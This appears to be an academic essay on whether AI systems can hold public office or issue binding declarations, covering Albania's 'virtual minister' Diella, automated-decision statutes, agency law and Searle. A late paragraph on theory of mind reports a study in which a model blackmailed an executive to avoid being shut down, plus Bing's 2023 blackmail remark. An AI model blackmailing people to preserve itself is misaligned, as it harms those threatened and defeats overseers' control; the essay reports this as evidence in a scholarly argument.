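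The argument doesn't exclude machines from every role. Miller writes that institutional duties depend on moral ones "frequently, if not invariably", but a complete exclusion would require the stronger claim, "invariably", and he doesn't argue for it. He even suggests that institutions could adjust some roles so that robots could occupy them, provided the roles had no built-in moral element. A post that allocates fishing permits by lottery might be such a role.

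It also doesn't follow from a duty's being derived from a moral need that whoever has the duty must be a moral agent. The applicant's need may explain why the city must help her, why it created the post and why the post comes with a deadline, but the deadline might still bind a holder who doesn't appreciate the need. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes moral agency from legal personhood, which it describes as a formal device that the law can confer on anything it treats as able to hold rights and duties. Miller might answer that a duty is empty if nobody can recognise it as a reason. When a company has a duty, its people can recognise the duty on its behalf, but if a model holds a post alone, perhaps nobody does.

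Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to duties. Hohfeld distinguishes duties from powers, so a model might be unable to owe the applicant a decision and still be able to change her position by issuing one. That power would carry no obligations, so it would be less than an authorised role, and few councils would want to create it.

Whether language models are moral agents depends partly on the technology and partly on what moral agency is. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), some philosophers think a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be enough, while others hold that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026) takes the second view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that the random element in how a model picks its next word is not choice, and that the model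 doesn't own its outputs as commitments. *Artificial Persons* (2026), however, cites a 2024 argument by Semler that something could have the core capacities for moral agency without being conscious.

Miller sides with the sceptics because he thinks robots don't care about anything. By care he means a combination of moral beliefs, intentions and emotions. Following Kant, he says that a being without moral emotions might comply with a rule against killing but couldn't comply for the rule's sake. If emotion is necessary, better reasoning won't make language models moral agents, though a different kind of machine might become one.

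### Discretionary judgement

Suppose the city's rules require proof that an applicant has lost her home, and a woman who has just left her violent husband arrives at eleven at night. On paper she still has a home, and her husband has the documents. The officer has to decide whether the rule should stop her from getting a room. Miller thinks many institutional roles involve cases like this, in which no clear rule applies, two rules conflict, or someone ought to set a rule aside.

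He argues that a robot can't do this because it can't recognise moral properties and has to rely on physical signs of them. Programmers might replace a ban on killing innocent people with an instruction not to fire at anyone who is unarmed or out of uniform. That could work against a regular army, but terrorists hide their weapons and change their clothes because they know what their enemies are looking for. Moral principles also depend on one another. Whether soldiers may put civilians at risk depends partly on whether the attack is necessary, so no physical sign can stand in for one principle taken alone.

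This argument does not exclude machines from posts whose rules settle every case. It also concerns the ability to do the job, and an officer with terrible judgement still has the authority to grant rooms. To exclude machines from office altogether, Miller has to add that something with no capacity for moral judgement, rather than a poor capacity, cannot hold the post at all. That is plausible enough for a thermostat, but a language model can at least discuss the woman's case.

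Language models have undermined the claim about machines more than any other part of the case. Miller describes robots as confined to specialised tasks under precise rules, but a language model can take an account of the woman's evening in ordinary words and mention both the violence and the purpose of the rule. OpenAI says it gives its models considerations to weigh in some grey areas because no single mechanical rule would do.

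Experiments on how well models handle such cases have given mixed results. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios with the moral features highlighted. When the researchers mixed the relevant features in with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Real case files are more like this second kind of test, since the only sentence about the husband may be on page thirty.

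Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They used a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Three leading models had scored between 68 and 72 per cent when they wrote ordinary answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked them to write checklists instead, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. This is good evidence that models can pick out moral considerations, but weaker evidence of judgement, because four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent even though their ordinary answers scored under 60. The task probably rewards long lists, since weak and strong models do almost equally well on it. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish listing considerations from organising them into an answer, and cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by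 more than 30 per cent.

A good answer also doesn't reveal how the model reached it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model that imitates the form of moral reasoning might have only moral performance. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, whatever their size, and that some gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. Such a model could explain why the woman needs a room and then refuse her one. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations. So Miller can no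 longer simply assert that machines fail to identify what matters morally, but his claim that they don't act for the sake of it remains largely untested.

He also argues that robots can't choose their ultimate ends and so can't help to determine what an institution is for. OpenAI's policy partly supports him, since the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. But a housing officer doesn't choose the ends of the housing office either. Miller replies that ends are often vague and that people at many levels have to specify them as circumstances change, as leaders in the Second World War had to decide what would count as winning. A model that treats the woman as homeless arguably also specifies the housing office's end slightly, even though someone else chose it.

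Schmitz and Bryson draw on Bernardo Zacka's work to argue for keeping human officers. They argue that a public service benefits from its officials' different moral dispositions, which correct and complement one another. One officer bends a rule that another would enforce, and a third questions an instruction that both had accepted. If one model replaced all of them, the city would lose this variety, however good the model's judgement was. But because the argument concerns the staff as a whole, it is a strong objection to giving one model twenty posts and only a weak objection to giving it one.

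### Speaking from a position

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, offer a different reason to doubt that a language model could be an officer. When a judge says "I sentence you to ten years", the words bind because of who says them, to whom and under what authority. During training, a model processes the judge's ruling and a forum post about it in the same way, as text to predict. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that models can reproduce the typical wording and tone of institutional speech without tracking what makes it institutional, which is that the speaker has a position, is bound by its obligations and is accountable to a public. They call the mismatch between what democratic life requires and what models represent the "democratic ontology deficit".

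This argument claims that models don't keep track of people's positions and that a model doesn't itself speak from one. The second claim is true of a model on a student's laptop. But Ceresa and Ceresa say the binding force of words comes from the situation in which someone utters them. If they are right, facts about training can't settle whether the housing office's model has a position, and we have to look at the office's arrangements to find out.

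Their experiment addresses the first claim. They gave three models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, asking the model to pretend to be, for example, a "communal" or an "independent" person in an everyday situation, such as seeing a child fall over in a park. They used the differences in the models' internal activity to build a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (communal), then presented 35 situations without either label to see where the models fell by default. All three models scored within 0.05 of zero on this scale, which they use to measure "role". On honesty, measured the same way, the models scored between 0.7 and 0.91.

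The experiment supports few conclusions about offices, because being communal is a trait of character, and a solitary, self-reliant woman can be an excellent housing officer. The everyday situations deliberately excluded institutional and workplace vocabulary, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can tell an officer's instruction from an applicant's. Honesty is also an odd benchmark, because dishonesty is a vice and independence isn't. When the contrast was between "accountable" and "independent", two of the three models fell clearly on the accountable side. Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured internal representations, not behaviour, and that larger models may differ from the small ones they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024.

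Their point about accountability doesn't depend on the experiment. A model could track everyone's position in the housing office perfectly and correctly state what an officer owes an applicant without being accountable to anyone for its own decisions.

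## The view that authority stays with the people or body using the system

If the model wrongly refuses an applicant a room, she may be unable to hold the model to account, but she can still appeal against the city. On the third view of machine authority, this is because the refusal was the city's decision. The model's letters have institutional effect because they settle who gets a room that night, but the power to produce that effect belongs to the officer in whose name the letters go out, or to the city itself.

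This view is compatible with Miller's claim that only moral agents can hold office, but doesn't depend on it. Someone could think that a machine might one day hold an office and still deny that any city has given it one. The view also explains why the model's letters take effect, which Miller's view leaves unclear. If the letter were the model's own act and the model couldn't hold office, the grant should fail, as the passer-by's does, but there is no reason for it to fail if the letter is the city's act.

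Brown and a defender of this view could agree about which applicants get a room and disagree only about who granted it. Their disagreement would have practical consequences if the city switched the model off. If the model was the officer for the northern district, the post is now vacant, and someone has to fill it before anybody there can get a room. If the model was only the means by which the city exercised its power, no post is vacant, and any authorised member of staff can decide the next claim.

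### Diella, Albania's "virtual minister"

Albania has come closer than any other country to giving an AI system a high office. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal, reportedly built on one of OpenAI's models. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as his new cabinet's minister for public tenders, one that nobody could bribe.

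The legal documents were more limited. President Bajram Begaj issued decree 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister, on 12 September 2025, and decree 333, which appointed the Council of Ministers, on 15 September. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that both decrees gave Rama the additional responsibility of setting up and running the virtual minister of artificial intelligence, "Diella".

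Rama relied on this wording when Diella gave a speech in parliament that included a complaint about people who had called it unconstitutional. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he gave Diella the floor on the grounds that the decree had made it part of his responsibilities. He seems to have counted the speech as part of his own speaking time, though a minister would presumably not have needed to use the prime minister's time.

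Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to repeal the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or statute, and breached the constitutional rules on appointing ministers. They said only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank, as NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported when the court sent the case to a plenary session on 27 November 2025. The judges considered the case on 26 May 2026, on the documents alone, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). A majority rejected the request on 8 October 2026, and the court published its reasons on 9 November.

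### Why the court dismissed the challenge

The court considered three kinds of case that it has the power to hear, and found that this was none of them.

The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the court found the disputed provisions were not normative, because they addressed one person, the incoming prime minister, and did not by themselves create any new power or state body. The court can also settle disputes between constitutional bodies about their powers. A fifth of the deputies can start such a dispute only if someone has interfered with a power that belongs to them as a group, and the 39 deputies hadn't identified such a power.

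The court's remaining option was to review whether a particular official was eligible for office. It found nothing in the decrees to show that Diella had become a member of the Council of Ministers or an official of any constitutional body. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* quotes the judges as saying that this was so whatever terminology the decrees used. The court therefore had no official whose eligibility it could check.

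The court therefore never examined the merits of the challenge. The broadcaster ATV rightly noted that the decision did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional. TV Klan's (2026) comment that the appointment remains in force is misleading. The decrees remain in force, but on the court's reading they didn't appoint Diella to anything.

In its reasons, the court described Diella as an AI platform that helps to process data on public tenders faster and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), a report based on the news agency ATSH, the court thought that Diella is not a ministry because it has no organisational structure, assets of its own or independent legal responsibility for its acts.

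More generally, the court held that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order under which public bodies exercise their powers. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) also reports. These powers come from the constitution and statute, and belong to the bodies and officials that the law names. Those bodies also remain responsible for anything they do with AI. The court added that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data.

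These statements don't all carry the same weight. The court had to find that Diella held no office in order to explain why the eligibility rules didn't apply, and it based that finding partly on Diella's lack of legal capacity. It didn't need the general statement about technological tools to dismiss the case. One judge agreed with the result but thought even the discussion of eligibility went too far. In his view, it was enough for dismissal that the provisions weren't normative, and the deputies hadn't asked the court to rule on anything else. He feared that ruling on more might stop people from bringing those questions to the court later.

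Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that the court should have examined the merits and repealed the provisions. According to 24 Ore's summary, they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot perform the role. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the legislation on how the government and the state administration are organised, and so was not just a political choice or a matter of image. Their position resembles Miller's, except that they require someone who can answer to parliament and the courts, and don't mention moral emotions.

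The majority's reading supports the view that authority stays with the body using the system, but the case was an easy one for that view. The decrees gave the responsibilities to Rama, so the court never had to consider a document meant to give a minister's powers to the software, like the bolder council's resolution. The court's general statement about tools doesn't settle such a case either, because it concerns a public body's use of a tool and rests on the principle that public powers come from law. An amendment to Albania's constitution giving a program power over tenders would also be law. The dissenters think the present constitution requires a minister to be a person, but an amendment could presumably change that too.

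### Three statutes on decisions by computer

Legislatures were writing rules for automated decisions long before Diella. Australia, Britain and Germany each have a general provision that gives a program's output official effect without giving the program a power of its own, though the provisions work in different ways.

Under section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, the minister may arrange for computer programs "under the Minister's control" to make decisions for which the minister is responsible, such as decisions on visas. The law treats the minister as having made these decisions. The section doesn't require the minister to have seen the application or known that it existed. This is what Searle calls a constitutive rule, under which the program's output (X) counts as the minister's decision (Y).

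A companion section lets the minister substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program wasn't functioning correctly. That power would be unnecessary if a faulty program's output were not a decision. Parliament seems to have assumed that a decision by a broken program is usually still the minister's decision, though a bad one, so such a decision is closer to an abuse than to a misfire.

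Under section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State can be made by an officer acting under his authority, or by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible. For some decisions, a contractor can be responsible for the computer instead. The section doesn't treat the Secretary of State as having done what the computer did.

On its face, this wording is the most favorable of the three to Brown, because it lists the computer alongside the officer as something that can make a decision. But the officer qualifies by acting under the Secretary of State's authority, whereas the computer qualifies only because someone else is responsible for running it. The section doesn't make the computer accountable to anyone or give it duties. A person can also be responsible for operating a computer without being responsible for judging each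 case it processes, so the section leaves room for decisions that no officer has looked at.

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter. Under section 35a, an authority may issue an administrative act, a binding ruling in an individual case, by automatic equipment without human involvement only if another legal provision permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or a margin of appreciation. An official has discretion if the law lets her choose between several outcomes. She has a margin of appreciation if the law lets her decide whether a vague term, such as "suitable", applies to the case, and the courts will only partly review her answer. An automated ruling belongs to the authority because the Act defines an administrative act as a measure that an authority takes.

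The Act also requires an authority that uses such equipment to consider important facts about the individual that the automatic procedure would miss. The conditions in Germany's social code are looser. It does not expressly ban automating discretionary decisions, and it allows automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Suppose the model refuses the claim of the woman who left her violent husband and has no documents to prove that she is homeless, although the rules allow the office to waive the documents. Under a law like Australia's, the city has refused her, even though the decision was discretionary, because the section covers decisions that the minister *may* make as well as those that he must. Under Germany's section 35a, the office shouldn't have automated the decision. But in German law an unlawful administrative act usually remains effective until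 someone sets it aside, unless the defect is grave and obvious, so she might still have to challenge the refusal.

All three provisions predate modern language models, and their drafters were presumably thinking of programs that apply fixed rules. The words "computer program" and "computer" are broad enough to cover a language model, but it is less clear that a minister "controls" a model in the sense the Australian drafters meant. Without such a statute, attribution is less certain. In *Pintarich* (2018), for example, an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion.

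### Agency law and the airline's chatbot

Companies usually have no such statutes, but they have always had to act through someone. Agency law sets out when one party, the agent, can change the legal position of another, the principal, and it distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority if the principal has agreed that she may act on its behalf. A hotel chain that hires a manager to rent out rooms gives her actual authority to do so. Apparent authority depends instead on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company had never appointed a managing director, but its board let one director, Kapoor, act as one. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The English Court of Appeal held that the company was bound, because it had allowed Kapoor to appear to have a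 managing director's usual authority, and the architects had relied on that.

The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. If a stranger sits down at a hotel's front desk and says he is the manager, his promises don't bind the hotel unless it has done something to make his claim believable. Likewise, a chatbot can't acquire apparent authority just by producing the sentence "I am authorised to offer you a refund", though it might matter that a company put the chatbot on its website under the heading "customer service".

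Actual authority fits a language model badly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, defines actual authority partly by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and it treats agency as a relationship that both parties consent to. Its commentary adds that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is an instrument of the person using it. Apparent authority seems to fit better because it depends on the company's conduct and the customer's beliefs, not on what goes on inside the chatbot. But if a program is an instrument, a court may not need apparent authority, because it can treat the chatbot's words as the company's own, as it would the words on a poster.

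A tribunal in British Columbia did roughly this in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. In fact, the airline didn't give the reduction after the journey, as explained on another page that the chatbot's answer linked to. When he applied, the airline refused.

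Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website, and the airline responsible for all the information there. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

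The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent in giving Moffatt inaccurate information, and it awarded him compensation for relying on it. It did not find that the chatbot had bound the airline to a new refund policy. If an officer had granted him the reduced fare, he could have claimed the fare itself. The chatbot had made a false statement about an existing policy, so the case is about assertion more than declaration. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, and the airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

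The case shows why a company might want to argue that its chatbot has authority. If a chatbot held a position of its own, the company deploying it could try to shift the blame to it. Treating the software as an instrument keeps the company responsible.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite *Moffatt* as an example of a deployer's responsibility for an automated agent's conduct, alongside *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a US federal court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was Workday, not its software, and in both cases the dispute was between legal persons.

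Blycha and colleagues also identify a problem for the whole approach, which they call the "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not under whose legal authority it acted or whether that authority was validly granted. In the housing office this is a small problem, because the city's name is on the letter. It is a bigger problem if the city's model negotiates with a hotel chain's booking agent, which then uses software from a third company. Everyone might agree that authority stays with whoever is using the system and still be unable to tell who that is. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each AI system to at least one identified legal person. The difficulty is real, though they may overstate how badly the courts would cope without a register, since they are promoting their own design for one.

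Public bodies also differ from companies in that an official usually can't extend her office's legal powers by appearing to have more than she does. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a local representative had told a farmer that a government corporation would insure his reseeded wheat, although the corporation's regulations excluded such crops. When drought destroyed the wheat, the US Supreme Court held that the corporation did not have to pay. If the housing model promises the applicant a room when the city has no power to house her, she might therefore be worse off than Moffatt, however official the letter looks.

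### Ludwig on proxy agency

Agency law specifies when one party's act binds another, but it doesn't explain why the act should count as something the other party *did*. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig addresses this question in "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014), using the example of a group that announces something through a spokesperson.

Suppose a company's spokeswoman tells reporters that the company will close a factory. Only she speaks, but the company has made an announcement. Ludwig believes that groups act only in so far as their members contribute to what happens. The example looks like a problem for him because the other members seem to have contributed nothing.

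His solution is that they have contributed by helping to set up and maintain the arrangement that gives her words their effect. In outline:

1. Some types of action are possible only for people who follow certain rules together, as two players do in chess.
2. Making an announcement for a group is part of such a practice. Members of the group and their audience accept that when a certain person speaks in a certain capacity, they will treat her words as the group's announcement.
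3. Their acceptance gives her a status function, that of spokesperson.
4. When she speaks in that capacity, the announcement therefore expresses the agency of the members as well as her own.

This account doesn't require a group mind or anyone's approval of each announcement. It can also explain why a housing officer's grant is the city's grant. The city's staff, its council and the hotels all contribute to a practice that gives her signature its effect. The residents' contribution is less clear, since many have never heard of the scheme, and counting mere tolerance as a contribution may be stretching the word.

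Much of this would still hold if a model replaced the spokeswoman. People could accept a rule that treats the model's output as the company's announcement, and they would contribute to the announcement by maintaining that rule. But in Ludwig's example the proxy is also a participant, because she understands the practice and speaks in order to make an announcement for the company. If the model does neither, the case lacks one of the two agents in Ludwig's example.

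A defender of attribution might say that this doesn't matter, because companies often make announcements without a proxy. For example, a press officer can write a statement in the evening and set a computer to publish it at nine the next morning. The company makes its announcement at nine, even if every employee is offline. Nobody would call the computer a spokesperson, because the press officer has used it as a tool with a delayed effect.

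A language model chooses the words, as the spokeswoman does, but like the computer it takes no part in the practice. The press officer knew exactly what the computer would publish, whereas an officer who lets a model write to applicants overnight knows only what sort of letters it has written before. If a letter can be attributed to her only when she decided what it would contain, this one cannot. It can if she needs only to have decided that the model's letters would count, but that is a much weaker connection between a person and a decision.

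### Decisions that nobody considered

The law does not require ministers to consider personally everything done in their names. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that a civil servant could requisition a factory on his minister's behalf, because no minister could attend personally to so many decisions. The court treated the civil servant's decision as the minister's own. But the civil servant had considered the matter himself, whereas no person considers an applicant's case in a fully automated housing office.

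It isn't always a problem if no person considers the individual case. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning held that the owner of an automatic car park offers drivers a contract by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and a driver accepts by driving up or putting money in. No employee considers whether to let that particular driver park. The owner did all the necessary thinking when setting the price and terms.

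A city could do the same with simple benefits. Suppose the council resolves to give a room to anyone who has lost their home to a fire or flood in the last week, and a program checks addresses against the fire brigade's records. The council has then effectively decided every case in advance, even if nobody there has heard of the applicants, and the program only identifies which cases qualify. Section 35a seems designed for programs of this kind, since a rule that leaves no discretion and no margin of appreciation gives nobody anything to consider.

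The case is different if the council resolves to give a room to anyone whose claim the model approves. The council has then chosen a procedure without a standard, or has chosen a standard as vague as "genuine need" and left the model to apply it. A body can still bind itself this way. A school that allocates its last places by lottery is bound by the result, and the result is its own decision in the sense that parents can hold the school to it. But the school has not judged one child more deserving than another.

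One can therefore accept that a letter's effects belong to the city without accepting that any judgement in it does. A statute can attribute a refusal to the city, but if the refusal includes the sentence "we have carefully considered your circumstances", the statute can't make that sentence true. This won't matter to many applicants, because they want a room, but it does matter to someone who had a right to have an official consider her situation. The woman who fled from her husband has such a right if the rules give the office discretion to waive the documents, and treating the model's refusal as an officer's doesn't give her that consideration.

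The obvious reply is that an officer's decision is valid even if she never opened the file. This shows that a decision can be attributed to someone even if nobody thought about the case, but something may still be missing when nobody did. The careless officer has broken a rule, whereas the automated office is designed to work without anyone reading the files.

A defender of attribution can also reply that the model did consider the woman's case, and read her file down to the sentence on page thirty. The city could then adopt the model's reasoning, as the minister in *Carltona* in effect adopted the civil servant's. This is probably the best reply available, but it treats the model as a junior official who does the thinking and has no power of his own, rather than as a rubber stamp or a poster. Brown would welcome the claim that the model does the thinking. Miller would deny that the model's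 processing of the file was the kind of consideration the woman had a right to, since on his account it can't recognise what matters morally about her evening.

Much then depends on what the people in charge can do. The Australian section requires the minister to have control, and the British one requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. Suppose the housing officer can limit what the model may grant, read a sample of its letters, stop it during the night and reverse its mistakes the next morning. The letters are then hers much as a manager's branch is his, even though she read almost none of them. If she can do none of these things, and couldn't understand the model's reasons even if she tried, the law may still treat every letter as her decision. The hotel would know from her name where to send the bill, but the applicant would learn very little from it about who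 had decided to let her stay there.

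## Whether making an institutional fact requires an intention

When the housing office's model writes to applicants overnight, nobody intends any particular grant. The officer is asleep, and the model may not be the sort of thing that intends anything. One might conclude that the model isn't making declarations at all:

1. To make a declaration, a speaker has to intend her words to bring about the fact they describe.
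2. A language model has no such intention.
3. Therefore, a language model can't make a declaration.

Brown thinks that AI systems and people can make the same declarations, and so rejects the first premise. But even if the argument is sound, the applicant may still have a room, because the grant might be someone else's declaration or might take effect without a new one.

### Searle on meaning and machines

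Searle's work supports both premises. In *Intentionality* (1983), he argues that a speaker means something by a sound only if she intends it to have "conditions of satisfaction". Someone practising her German and someone reporting the weather may both say "es regnet", but only the second intends the sound to be true if it is raining and false if it isn't. Someone making a declaration intends to make her words true by saying them. A registrar who reads out the marriage formula at a rehearsal has no such intention, so she doesn't marry the couple in front of her.

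The rehearsal is weaker evidence that an intention is required than it seems, because the law may not count a rehearsal as a ceremony, whatever the registrar intends. If she recited the formula at the real wedding while thinking about something else, the couple would presumably be married. Searle could reply that she still meant to conduct a wedding when she began.

Searle's best-known argument about machines, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), supports the second premise. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass back others. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he has no idea what the characters mean. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough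 for understanding. The characters have meaning only because Chinese speakers use them, and he would presumably say the same of the words "your claim is granted" when a model produces them.

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument object that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand a word of Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years.

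### Tiehen's causal argument

Justin Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) tries to avoid that dispute. Tiehen takes no position on whether language models have intentions. He claims only that they can't have intentions *about mental states*, which he thinks speech acts require. His argument has four premises:

1. No system can learn what causes what from statistical data alone, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
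2. Language models learn from statistical data alone and start with no causal assumptions, so they don't understand causation.
3. A theory of mind, which lets us explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, is a theory about causes. Language models therefore don't have one.
4. A speech act requires an intention about the audience's mental states, which is impossible without a theory of mind. Language models therefore can't perform speech acts.

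The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about. Church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if people had prayed for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation alone is also consistent with prayer causing rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not entail P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain), where "do" marks something we bring about. Someone deciding whether to pray for rain needs to know whether the second inequality holds.

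Tiehen bases the third premise on the view that ordinary people hold a rough psychological theory, with clauses such as "fear causes flight". Something that doesn't know what causation is couldn't understand these clauses. He bases the fourth on an analysis by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which a speaker who asserts that it is raining must intend to make her listener believe it, partly through the listener's recognising that intention. Tiehen extends this requirement to declarations, but concedes that he hasn't argued for it and that his conclusion may not follow on theories that don't require speakers to think about minds.

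His second premise is doubtful, because a model's training text includes people's explanations of what caused what and their reports of experiments, so it isn't much like a table of prayers and rainfall. Tiehen would say that the model learns only which words tend to go together. But developers now also train many models by trial and error. When a model changes a line of code, runs the program and finds that the error has gone, it has intervened in something like Pearl's sense, and premises about passive data don't cover this kind of training.

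Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. GPT-4 passed an updated version. In a 2024 study that Tiehen cites, it correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order mental states (what I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82 per cent for people.

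Tiehen has two replies. First, a model could get these answers from statistical relations between words for mental states. We have to infer Joanna's pain from her crying, but in a sentence about Joanna the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". Second, a system that understood minds would constantly use this ability to lie, threaten and plead for what it wanted, and Tiehen finds very little evidence that models do. He discusses Microsoft's Bing, which told a philosopher in 2023 that it could blackmail him but didn't follow this up or seem to have a goal. He says regular lies or threats of blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far more compelling evidence than test scores.

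Tiehen's evidence on this point dates from 2023 and 2024, and later results weaken it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so this isn't the constant, everyday use of a theory of mind that Tiehen asks for. But unlike Bing's outburst, the threat exploited something the executive wanted to hide and had an obvious purpose. Tiehen could return to his first reply and say that the model had picked up the pattern of a blackmail story, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count as evidence of a theory of mind.

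The fourth premise is weakest for declarations. Strawson's own paper, *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964), distinguishes an umpire giving a batsman out from someone giving a warning. A warning depends on the listener recognising what the speaker is trying to do, but the batsman is out under the rules of cricket whether or not he recognises the umpire's intention. The umpire normally intends to give him out, but forming that intention requires understanding cricket more than understanding the batsman's mind.

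### Intending the act and intending the rule

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle imagines a banknote that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor. Nobody ever spends it or thinks of it as money, but it is money because people accept a rule that notes of that kind count as money. He later called such rules "standing declarations". For example, if the rule is that the monarch's eldest child succeeds, a king's eldest daughter becomes queen the moment he dies, even if everyone at court is asleep.

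An intention can lie behind a particular act or behind the rule that gives such acts their effect. A parliament that offers someone the crown intends that person to be queen, but when it passes a law of succession, it settles who will reign in two hundred years without having anyone in mind.

The argument against the model assumes that each grant needs its own intention. But suppose the council resolves that any letter from the model counts as a grant. The letter then meets the condition in the rule, as the king's death did, and the council makes the declaration by passing the resolution. On Searle's views, the applicant would have her room even though the model had declared nothing.

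Sometimes nobody intends even the rule, as when Sally became the boss simply because the group kept waiting for her.

### Law without an intending author

Rabanos and Spaić (2026) apply a similar thought to legislation in *The Death of the Legal Author*. They attribute to Joseph Raz and many other legal philosophers the view that a legislature makes law only by expressing an intention to make it, and that interpreting a statute means looking for the legislature's intention. On this view, a text from a language model couldn't be law, and nobody could interpret it.

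They distinguish three intentions a legislator might have. She has a *type* intention if she means to make a law, a *token* intention if she means to produce a law with this particular text, and a *causal* intention if she means to change how people behave. She can have some of these without the others. For example, a government may pass a law just to comply with the rules of an international organisation, without wanting anybody to do anything differently.

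Rabanos and Spaić then combine three ideas to argue that law can do without an intending author:

- An artefact's function can come from how people use it, so a text may be law because a community uses it as law.
- The Swedish legal philosopher Karl Olivecrona thought that a statute influences people because it has gone through certain formalities and received the label "law". On his account, it doesn't express anyone's will.
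- Francesca Poggi argues that the members of a legislature share an intention to follow a procedure and accept its result, but no identifiable intention about what the text means. Readers just assume that there is one.

Judges already choose among the possible meanings of a text, and Rabanos and Spaić think they could do this for a text whose author meant nothing by it.

Rabanos and Spaić end by imagining a tribe without laws that finds a book of rules, meets and decides to live by it. A member then discovers that the text came from a thousand cats jumping on typewriters, and that a person had only collected the passages that made sense. Rabanos and Spaić think the book can still be the tribe's law, which seems right.

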